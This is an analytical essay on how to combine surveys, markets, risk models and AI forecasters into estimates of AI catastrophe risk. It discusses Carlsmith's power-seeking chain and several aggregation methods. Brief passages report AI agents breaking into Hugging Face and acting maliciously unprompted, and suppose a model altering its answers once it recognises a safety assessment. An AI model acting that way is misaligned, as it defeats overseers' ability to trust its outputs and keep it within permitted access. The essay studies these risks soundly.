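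The usual reply is that interest rates also depend on public debt, central banks and how many people are saving for retirement. Investors who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which would push rates down. A few worried traders can't move a market worth trillions, and they would profit only if others came to agree with them early enough for them to spend the money. Chow and colleagues can fairly answer that large investors have strong reasons to notice anything that would transform the economy. This is more convincing for rapid growth, which leaves investors time to profit, than for a sudden catastrophe.

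Even if the theory is right, extinction risk would have only a small effect on interest rates. In a simple model, a yearly chance of extinction adds about the same amount to the real interest rate. Hubinger's 10% per decade would add about one percentage point. The concerned group's 20% by 2100, spread evenly, would add 0.3 points, and the sceptics' 0.12% would add almost nothing. Ordinary economic news can move long-term rates by 0.3 points within weeks, so we can't tell from interest rates which group is right. They are better evidence against a widespread expectation of imminent extinction or explosive growth. Rising rates would be harder to interpret, because companies borrowing heavily to build data centres can push rates up even if no one expects a catastrophe.

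## How should risk models and AI forecasters be combined with human judgement?

A market price or a panel's median gives an official a number without the reasoning behind it. A risk model breaks the reasoning into steps, each with its own probability, so people can find where they disagree. The best-known model of AI catastrophe is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. In 2023 Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, asked a group of them to do the same after reading his report.

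| Step, if the earlier ones happen | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can plan and understands power becomes affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| Companies and governments have strong reasons to use it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it look useful | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| The damage grows until humanity loses control for good | 40% | 5% |
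| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, by multiplication | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, with probabilities that multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. But for the last three steps, their probabilities multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. The two sides mostly disagree about whether people could contain a dangerous system once it had begun to misbehave. A survey that collected only a final number would not have shown this.

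Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he doubted that he could infer much about 2070 from their record on short-term questions. By then he had raised his own estimate to about 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps, so a critic can't tell which figures he changed.

### How multiplying steps can mislead

When Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated the probability of the whole chain directly, the group's figure was 1%, five times the product of its figures for the steps. A group's typical estimates for each step needn't multiply to its typical estimate for the whole chain. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 10% each and another gives them 90% each. Their estimates for both steps together are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. But their average estimate for each step is 50%, and 50% of 50% is only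 25%. Some superforecasters may also have distrusted the chain and estimated the overall probability another way. Under either explanation, 1% is closer to what the group believed.

Multiplying one forecaster's probabilities for each step can also mislead. Suppose she thinks each of six steps to disaster is 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened, which makes the whole chain 74% likely. If caution leads her to say 80% for each step, the product falls to 26%. If the organisers instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to be safe, and she says 80% for each, the chance of safety is 26% and the risk is 74%. A long list of requirements lowers the estimated chance of whichever outcome it describes, disaster or safety. A single chain also leaves out every other route to the same disaster.

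In 2022 a health economist argued that most people had overestimated AI risk because they ignored how uncertain each step is. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI to estimate the probability of each step in a chain much like Carlsmith's, assuming that AGI is built. A computer then combined different people's answers, picking one for each step and multiplying them, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and the geometric mean of all the results was 1.6%, because a single low answer makes the whole product low.

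That figure depends on two choices, and the economist later supplied enough numbers to separate them.

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Critics objected to both choices. One imagined a forecaster who gives all six steps 10% and another who gives them all 99%, so their totals are one in a million and 94%. Mixing their answers creates combinations that are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, which neither forecaster believes. The average risk across all possible mixtures is 2.6%, while the average of the two forecasters' own totals is 47%. The economist replied, correctly, that answers to different steps were only modestly correlated in his survey, but mixing them still cut the linear pool by almost half.

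The other objection, long made against the logarithmic pool, is that it gives too low a figure if the estimates come from rival theories and one of them must be right. Uncertainty about the steps doesn't settle that argument, because when respondents' answers to each step are combined at random, the average product still equals the product of the average answers. His calculation therefore doesn't show that AI risk is lower than people thought. He was right that it would be valuable to learn whether the true risk is near the top or the bottom of the range. His respondents disagreed most about containment, as did Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Those who called themselves experts put the chance of failing to contain a misbehaving system at about three in four, and the others put it at about one in two.

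### Scenario models and Bayesian networks

Carlsmith's chain describes one very broad path to disaster. Analysts who advise on nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks, have begun building more detailed models, partly because new rules call for AI companies to estimate such risks. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare the two leading methods and report the views of 22 experts at a workshop. Several of them helped develop one method or the other, so they have a stake in the field, but they are frank about its weaknesses.

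The first method builds scenarios. An analyst chooses a specific one, such as a criminal gang using AI to attack hospitals, and calculates

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that every step succeeds × harm per success.

Records of past attacks supply starting figures for a world without AI. Experts then judge how much AI changes each figure, using AI models' scores on hacking tests as a guide. In cybercrime, AI could increase the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, their chance of success, or the damage they cause. Since the experts are unsure, the analyst gives each figure a range instead of a single value. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the yearly loss, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses.

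The second method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors, including defences, with arrows from each factor to those it directly influences. Each factor has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the factors that point to it. New evidence about one factor also changes the probabilities of the factors connected to it. The analyst uses the network to estimate the chance that the risk exceeds a threshold set in advance, such as $1 billion of damage in a year, which could trigger an audit or delay a product.

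These tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no factor that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### What assuming independence does

Suppose criminals make ten AI-assisted attacks on hospitals each year. To succeed, an attack must break in, avoid detection and shut down the hospital's systems. Each step works 30% of the time, and a successful attack costs $200 million. If the steps are independent, an attack succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, and the expected yearly loss is $54 million. Losses reach $1 billion in a year only if at least five attacks succeed, and the chance of that is about three in a million.

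Now suppose the steps share a cause. There is a 25% chance that the criminals' AI tools are strong this year, in which case each step works 90% of the time. Otherwise each works 10% of the time. The average for each step is still 30%, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. But the chance that an attack succeeds is

0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 18.3%.

The expected loss rises from $54 million to about $366 million. The chance of losing $1 billion rises to 24%, because strong tools would help all ten attacks at once. An expert who checked each step separately would find nothing wrong with the first calculation.

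A Bayesian network can include the strength of the tools as a factor with arrows to all three steps. If the police then learn that one attacker has broken in, the chance that the tools are strong rises from 25% to 75%, and the chance that this attack succeeds rises to 61%. If the steps were independent, the chance of success would rise to 9%. A scenario model can also capture this dependence if the computer first draws the strength of the tools and then the steps. If it draws the three steps separately, the average chance of success stays at 2.7%, however wide the ranges are.

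Assuming independence can also make a risk look too high. Suppose any one of three attacks would cause a disaster if it succeeded, and each has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 66% if they are independent, but 45% if they all depend on the same tools, because they then tend to succeed or fail together.

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that factors are independent, and modellers can rarely justify that assumption. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But five factors form ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors form 45. Estimating all those relationships can add more uncertainty than it removes. In the hospital example, the analyst would have to guess the 25%, the 90% and the 10%. Still, making a rough allowance for one or two shared causes seems better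 than assuming independence, which is also a guess and often an implausible one.

Another limit of detailed models is that they can include only some of the ways AI could do harm, so several workshop participants regarded their totals as lower bounds. A low total therefore can't show that a system is safe. The models are more useful for comparing safeguards. Two models' estimates of yearly losses may differ tenfold, yet in both, screening customers may prevent more harm than training hospital staff, and a regulator could act on that shared result.

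### When a model and a survey are one source

An official might receive three estimates of the same risk: 10% from a survey of experts, 10% from a model, and 1% from a separate panel. A simple average gives 7%. But if the model's inputs came from the experts who answered the survey, that average counts their opinion twice. Counting it once gives 5.5%.

The error is much larger if the official treats the survey and the model as independent evidence. If she started at 1%, each 10% estimate would multiply her odds by 11, and the two together would take her to 55%. If both estimates are based on the same beliefs, she should stop at 10%.

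Double counting is hard to avoid because models of AI risk depend heavily on expert opinion. There are no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and tests of AI models measure ability, not how often criminals use it successfully, so experts have to estimate the rest. Even experts who have never met may have read the same test results. Good Judgment's superforecasters had read Carlsmith's report, so their estimates weren't fully independent of his.

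Before combining estimates, an official should ask where each important input came from. Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping a record of each assumption in a model, the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it, mainly so that they know what to revise when circumstances change. The same record would show that two reports relied on the same six virologists. Experiments can replace some of the guesses. For example, a trial that randomly gives novices access to AI can measure one step of a biological scenario, but it can't check the whole model.

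### Three ways to add a model to a panel

The simplest way is to treat the model as one more forecaster and give it a weight in the pool. This makes sense if the model uses data that the panel hasn't seen, such as a company's confidential records of attempted misuse. If the model's inputs came from the panel, its weight should be close to zero. Weather forecasters choose such weights by checking how well each model predicted past weather, but for AI catastrophe the weight would be a matter of judgement.

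A model can also supply the starting probability. Suppose it estimates a 2% chance of a serious attack next year, and a forecaster learns that police have found a gang preparing one. If that news is three times as likely when an attack is coming as when one isn't, the odds triple and the estimate becomes 5.8%. This works well when the model summarises a long record and the forecaster adds something recent, but it fails if the forecaster adjusts for evidence the model already includes.

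Alternatively, the organisers can give forecasters the model's inputs and let them disagree with individual steps. The organisers then pool only the forecasters' final probabilities, so the model influences the result through the forecasters and isn't counted separately. Forecasters may stay close to the first number they see, so the organisers should collect estimates before and after revealing the model. If the second set is much closer together, they should ask whether the forecasters learned something from the model or merely copied it.

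For catastrophic risks, the last method is the best of the three, because there is no track record for setting a model's weight and forecasters can allow for scenarios the model leaves out. The 17.3% and 9.6% figures in the economist's survey illustrate why organisers should also pool people's totals, not their answers to each step.

### How AI forecasters do on live questions

AI systems could do some of this work far more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI forecasts on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. *ForecastBench* (2024) reported the first results, in which expert human forecasters ("superforecasters") clearly beat the best language model. By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, and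 systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median. Earlier in 2026, the best AI system's error on those questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

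The comparison is imperfect because the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and share prices, and that if developers enter enough systems, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this argument, but its points are fair. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

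*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) notes that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price with each market question, so a system can score well by copying it. Systems can't do this for AI catastrophe, which has no good market price. By 11 August, 527 forecasters had entered ForecastBench. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price. None, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, reliably beat it.

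Metaculus runs a more direct contest, FutureEval, in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. The score compares the probabilities that two teams gave to the outcomes that occurred. A score of −12 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the human team did, for example 44% instead of 50%. The table shows how a team of the ten best AI systems scored against a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

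| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better. It doesn't prove the teams were equal either, since the reported p-value of 0.935 means either could really have been about six points ahead. Individual professionals took the top four places in a combined ranking, and six of the top ten. An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a separate competition open to the public, for the first time in September (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on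 social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close.

So an official can reasonably treat the best AI systems as equal to top human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within months. Questions about AI policy are often less ordinary. For example, a government that wants to know how a licensing law would change the risk needs a conditional forecast, an estimate of what would happen if the law passed. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on standard questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed superforecasters. AI systems, like people, have also underestimated AI progress. Alexander cites a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one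 of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year.

### What repeated runs can and can't fix

If the same AI system answers a question twice, it may find different news articles and give different probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to combine such answers. In its system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, several copies of a language model search the news and forecast separately. The table shows Brier scores on one set of ForecastBench questions.

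| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| A language model reads the ten answers and picks one | 0.1191 |
| A language model reads the ten answers and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| A language model searches for facts to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The plain average of the ten answers was hard to beat. A language model that only read the answers did worse because it gave too much weight to unusual ones. The method that did better had the model look up whatever the runs disagreed about, such as how often similar events had happened. Even then, Alur and colleagues used the new forecast only when the model's confidence in its correction was high, and otherwise kept the average. A human panel could copy this procedure by checking disputed facts before arguing about probabilities.

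The system's forecasts were also too cautious. When an event was about 85% likely, a language model might forecast 60%. Alur and colleagues corrected for this by extremizing the forecasts, which meant multiplying their log-odds by 1.73. This lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median. The improvement was bigger than the one from averaging ten runs.

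An official shouldn't apply that correction to a forecast of AI catastrophe. It would turn 10% into 2.2% and 2% into 0.12%. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, so it is weak evidence about whether language models exaggerate the probability of rare disasters.

These results came from questions that had already resolved, so the system may have found the answers online. Alur and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of search results leaked such information, and that the effect on accuracy was tiny. On 1,610 harder questions from actively traded markets, the system did worse than the market price, scoring 0.126 to the market's 0.111. But a pool that gave about a third of the weight to the system and the rest to the price scored 0.106, better than either. This is good evidence that an AI forecaster can improve a pool even when it is less accurate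 than the other members, if it makes different mistakes.

### Why copies of one model are not independent

Ten runs of one system share their training, so they largely make the same mistakes. Averaging removes only the part of the error that changes from run to run. If *V* is the typical variance between runs and *B* is the Brier score that an unlimited number of runs would reach, the expected score of the mean of *N* runs is

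*B* + *V*/*N*.

The scores for one run and ten runs imply that *V* is about 0.0047 and *B* about 0.1135. Ten runs therefore give nine-tenths of the improvement possible from averaging, and a million more would lower the score only from 0.1140 to 0.1135. The remaining error comes from mistakes that all the runs share and from the unpredictability of the events.

Systems with different names can share mistakes too. When Metaculus surveyed the developers of the AI systems after the spring FutureEval contest, the ten most successful who replied had all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine had used GPT-5.4. Adding more systems can also make a team worse. Wilson reports that in the summer contest, a team of the ten best systems scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Many of the additional systems were presumably less accurate.

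It therefore makes sense to average five or ten runs of a system and count the result as one forecaster. If each run counted separately, a hundred runs of the same system could outvote a panel of twenty people. An official who adds a system based on another company's model should use resolved questions to check whether the two systems tend to be wrong at the same time. If they do, they should share a single weight.

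The same caution applies inside risk models, where some analysts now use language models in place of scarce experts. Jackson and colleagues cite research finding that language models' estimates closely matched those of human experts. But the models may only be repeating published expert opinion, which would add no new evidence. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being assessed. A more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a safety assessment and change its answers accordingly. Officials should therefore publish estimates of AI risk with and without the AI forecasters, and rely on AI forecasters mainly for inputs that someone can soon check.

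## Should the disagreement be reduced to one probability?

An official can combine surveys, markets and models into a single probability, but it isn't clear that a government should act on it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't use estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models that anyone can download and change. They don't object to researchers making such forecasts or to companies using them.

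### The case against using a number

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts. They argue that nobody has any of these for extinction from AI. They also hold that a government owes the public a justification before it limits people's freedom, and that these forecasts can't provide one.

Forecasters have no base rate for human extinction from AI because there are no past cases, and calling the probability a personal belief doesn't solve the problem. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek to argue that the forecaster still has to decide whether to treat it as a case of new technology going wrong or of a species dying out, and each description suggests a different probability.

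Since 2024, a record of smaller AI harms has begun to grow. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses three incidents from 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also warns that companies may not report other incidents.

Even a complete record might be of little help in estimating the chance of extinction. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, gives an example in which researchers catalogued over 13,000 terrorist attacks and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks that deadly occur. Extending the trend to the whole human population gives a chance of about three in a billion that terrorism causes extinction within 50 years. But killing everyone would take an attack about ten million times deadlier than the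 largest in the data, and a slight bend in the trend would make the estimate a thousand times smaller. The lack of past cases is still a good objection to extinction estimates, though it is a weaker objection to estimates for accidents like those already on record.

A theory can sometimes provide an estimate when there are no past cases. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate the chance of one from the frequency of small impacts and the physics of large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and a co-author, 2026) comes closest by listing ways humanity could survive and deriving rough estimates of the risk from the chance that all of them fail. If there are four ways and each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6%. A fifth way that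 nobody had thought of, with the same chance of failing, would halve that. The estimates still depend on people's judgements, which the list only organises. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, experiments can now measure some of the steps, so this objection to using one probability has weakened for those risks but not for extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't justify the estimates either. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. They calculate that we would need about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that this forecaster would get the worse Brier score. We would need about a hundred million with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

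These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, luck affects them almost equally, and around 100,000 questions are enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. A platform could therefore identify people who exaggerate everyday rare risks, but it would still have to assume that someone who judges dam failures well also judges AI well. The 2022 tournament gives little support to that assumption, because its more accurate forecasters were about as worried about the long term as the others. The tournament also weakens another claim by Narayanan and Kapoor, that superforecasters' estimates deserve more trust than AI experts', because the two groups have been almost equally accurate so far.

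They also suspect that unsure forecasters exaggerate by reporting the high end of their range, because a logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% to something that happens. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a number near the high end can be the right one to report. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million gets the best expected score by saying about 0.5%, the average of the two, which is also the correct probability given those beliefs.

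### Does refusing a number avoid a judgement?

A government that refuses to use a number still has to decide whether to restrict AI. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. They also make a rough numerical judgement of their own. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate as optimistic, they replied that it was about a thousand times too high to be called optimistic, which would put the limit for optimism at about 0.015%.

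Cosmos Institute reasonably points out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They fund several approaches, start with cheap measures they can reverse, and watch for agreed warning signs. This assumes that the danger is large enough to justify some spending, but doesn't require deciding whether the probability is 2% or 10%. The approach works less well when a government has to choose between an expensive licensing system and nothing.

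Numbers also make disagreements visible. If Carlsmith and the superforecasters who read his report had all called an AI catastrophe "possible", nobody would have noticed that they disagreed mainly about whether people could contain a dangerous system. For extinction, numbers can only show where people disagree, but for questions that resolve soon, they also let us check who was right. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. By 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, they gave 70%, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen.

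Uncertainty by itself is not a reason to do nothing. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that people will develop, within a decade, a technology humanity might not survive. *Radical Optionality* (2026) adds that waiting for certainty has risks too. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, which would help whatever the level of risk. They oppose licensing powerful models, partly because many products would then depend on a few models and share their weaknesses. That may be right, but it's a prediction about an untried policy, and they have no more past cases to support it than extinction forecasters have for their predictions.

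They continued to oppose "extraordinary" restrictions in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay objects that such measures target "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones", as quoted by Stephen Downes, who disagrees with it. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for chatbot errors, but nobody can demonstrate extinction in advance. Their principle of public justification holds that the state shouldn't restrict people because of beliefs they can reasonably reject. If that is right, it is hard to see why companies may expose people to a danger they can reasonably refuse to accept.

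One reader of the 2024 essay raised a different problem, which is that AI risk has no clear baseline. Climate scientists can estimate how much the planet would warm if nobody tried to cut emissions, because companies gain little from cutting them unless governments or customers give them a reason. An AI company has to make its product do what users want in order to sell it, so it would do some safety work anyway. When the Delphi experts estimated the risk "without additional safeguards", each had to guess how much.

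I agree that an extinction estimate alone doesn't justify a costly restriction, but that isn't a good reason to stop asking for estimates.

### Belief and Plausibility

Officials could also ask for something other than a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it.

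Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6. At most four sides can have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance about the unseen sides. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that number doesn't show that we haven't seen the other three.

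For AI, Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities but also ask, separately, how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. Scribner mentions evidence of both kinds. AI agents have recently acted maliciously without instructions, which is some evidence of danger. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, which is evidence against a catastrophe soon, but not against one in 2060.

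### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% confident that there will be a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. Both claim no ignorance, so they put the other 85% and 80% on "no catastrophe". To combine them, Lohn multiplies each part of one expert's confidence by each part of the other's:

- both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%
- both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%
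- they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 29%

Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and rescales the rest to 100%. Catastrophe then has a Belief of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%, and an equal Plausibility because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule instead counts the contradictions as ignorance, which gives catastrophe a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because both think a catastrophe is unlikely, and Dempster's rule treats their estimates as two separate pieces of evidence against it. If neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, the rule multiplies their odds, which is correct if both started at 50% and then found independent evidence. If they had both started at 1%, the same 15% and 20% would be evidence of danger, and the right combined probability would be 81%. As with extremizing, the result depends on the choice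 of reference point, but Dempster's rule implicitly sets it at 50%.

Independence matters even more in a larger group. If ten experts all say 20%, Dempster's rule gives a probability of about one in a million. Combining all ten at once with Yager's rule gives a Belief of almost zero and a Plausibility of 89%. If all ten based their estimates on the same report, both rules count that report ten times, even though the answer should still be 20%.

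The result also depends on what the experts meant by the confidence they didn't assign to a catastrophe, and on how much the analyst trusts them. The experts might have meant that they don't know whether there will be a catastrophe, rather than that there won't be one. An analyst who trusts each expert only 30% might multiply their figures by 0.3 and count the other 70% as ignorance.

| The rest of the experts' confidence | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
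|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| No catastrophe, but experts only 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| No catastrophe, but experts only 30% reliable | Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |
| No catastrophe, but experts only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pool | 5.2% | 75% |

Lohn suggests the logarithmic pool for experts who have read the same articles, and most AI forecasters are closer to this than to being independent. But the brief gives a mistaken reason for preferring it to an average. A footnote says external Bayesianity means that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. As *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) explains, it means that a group gets the same result whether it updates on shared evidence before or after pooling. Plain averaging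 also has the property the footnote describes. Experts A and B end up with a quarter of the weight each and C with half, whether A and B combine before C joins them or each combines with C first and the two results are then averaged. The mistake doesn't affect the brief's calculations.

Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts strongly disagree. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that the next AI disaster will be a cyberattack, another is 99% sure it will be an epidemic, and each leaves 1% for a power failure. The combined estimate is then 100% for a power failure, because it's the only outcome neither expert has ruled out. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made this kind of example famous, and Lohn accepts that such paradoxes are a serious shortcoming.

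### Can two groups 250 times apart share a Belief?

At the start of the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' estimate was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn shows that both groups could still have had the same Belief in catastrophe.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
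| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

The implied probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it. For the concerned group, that is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. On this reading, the groups agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, but disagree on how strong the evidence against it is and how much is unknown.

The example depends on that formula, which leaves out ignorance. Another simple rule is to split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes. This gives probabilities of about 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group, a twofold gap instead of a 250-fold one. The groups also cited different historical evidence, which makes equal Beliefs unlikely, as Lohn acknowledges. The organisers could have settled the matter by asking both groups Lohn's two questions.

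Belief and Plausibility have practical drawbacks too. Forecasters have had years of practice at stating probabilities and learning from their scores, but hardly any at stating Beliefs. A newspaper could also report the concerned group's figures in this example as "AI catastrophe 99.85% plausible", which would alarm readers even though the figure mostly reflects ignorance. The two extra questions are more useful than the formulas for combining the answers.

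### Other ways to report the disagreement

The simplest alternative to a single probability is to report quantiles, the values that given shares of the answers fall below. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, the median was 3%, and a quarter said 12% or more. Three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. These figures show how much opinions differed, but not how unsure each person was, since everyone might have been certain of a different number.

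Separate figures for each group show that the disagreement has a pattern. An official who reads "sceptics 0.12%, concerned group 20%" will ask why the groups differ, which she might not do after reading a single figure of 9.8%. But she can also pick the group she prefers, and the figures hide disagreement within each group. The figures should come with the reasons behind them. *Why They Disagree*, a study of AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates disputes about definitions, facts, causes and morals, which is a useful way to organise those reasons.

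An official could also keep the whole set of probabilities from 0.12% to 20% without choosing a best one, an approach philosophers call imprecise probability. The official then updates every probability in the set on new evidence. If everyone agrees that a laboratory finding multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, the set becomes 1.2% to 71%. The highest odds are still about 200 times the lowest, because evidence that everyone interprets the same way can't resolve disagreement about the initial probabilities. Keeping the set makes that disagreement visible, but it treats careful and careless estimates alike, and officials need a further rule when different probabilities in the set favour different policies.

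Climate and intelligence assessments rate likelihood and confidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "unlikely" for a chance of up to 33%, "very unlikely" for up to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for up to 1%. It also rates its confidence from very low to very high, depending on the evidence and how well it agrees. US intelligence analysts use similar ratings, and their rules bar them from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

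These scales work badly for AI catastrophe. The IPCC would call the concerned group's 20% "unlikely", a mild word for that chance of losing humanity's future. It would call both 0.9% and one in a million "exceptionally unlikely". The lowest category on the US scale is 1% to 5%, so the scale has no term for the sceptics' 0.12%. Readers learn even less from words without a scale. A 2026 European Union text on EUR-Lex says that advanced AI models are increasing "the probability and severity of cyber incidents", from which a bank can learn the direction of the change but not its size. The EU's code of practice lets AI companies describe risks in numbers, words or both, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

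### How readers understand these formats

Experiments suggest that people understand probability phrases better when numbers appear beside them. David Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested the IPCC's phrases on members of the public in 24 countries. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each phrase, readers' answers moved closer to the intended meaning.

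Ranges also create problems. In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory found that people shown the same range disagreed about which values in it were most likely. Adding a best estimate led more people to think the middle values were likelier, and simple graphs reduced the disagreement. For AI risk, a best estimate could mislead readers into thinking that most experts are near the middle when they are split into two camps.

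Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, to test whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust, as officials sometimes fear. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and vague verbal warnings reduced it more. But the experiments concerned facts such as unemployment figures, where the ranges are narrow. A range from 0.12% to 20% might well affect trust more.

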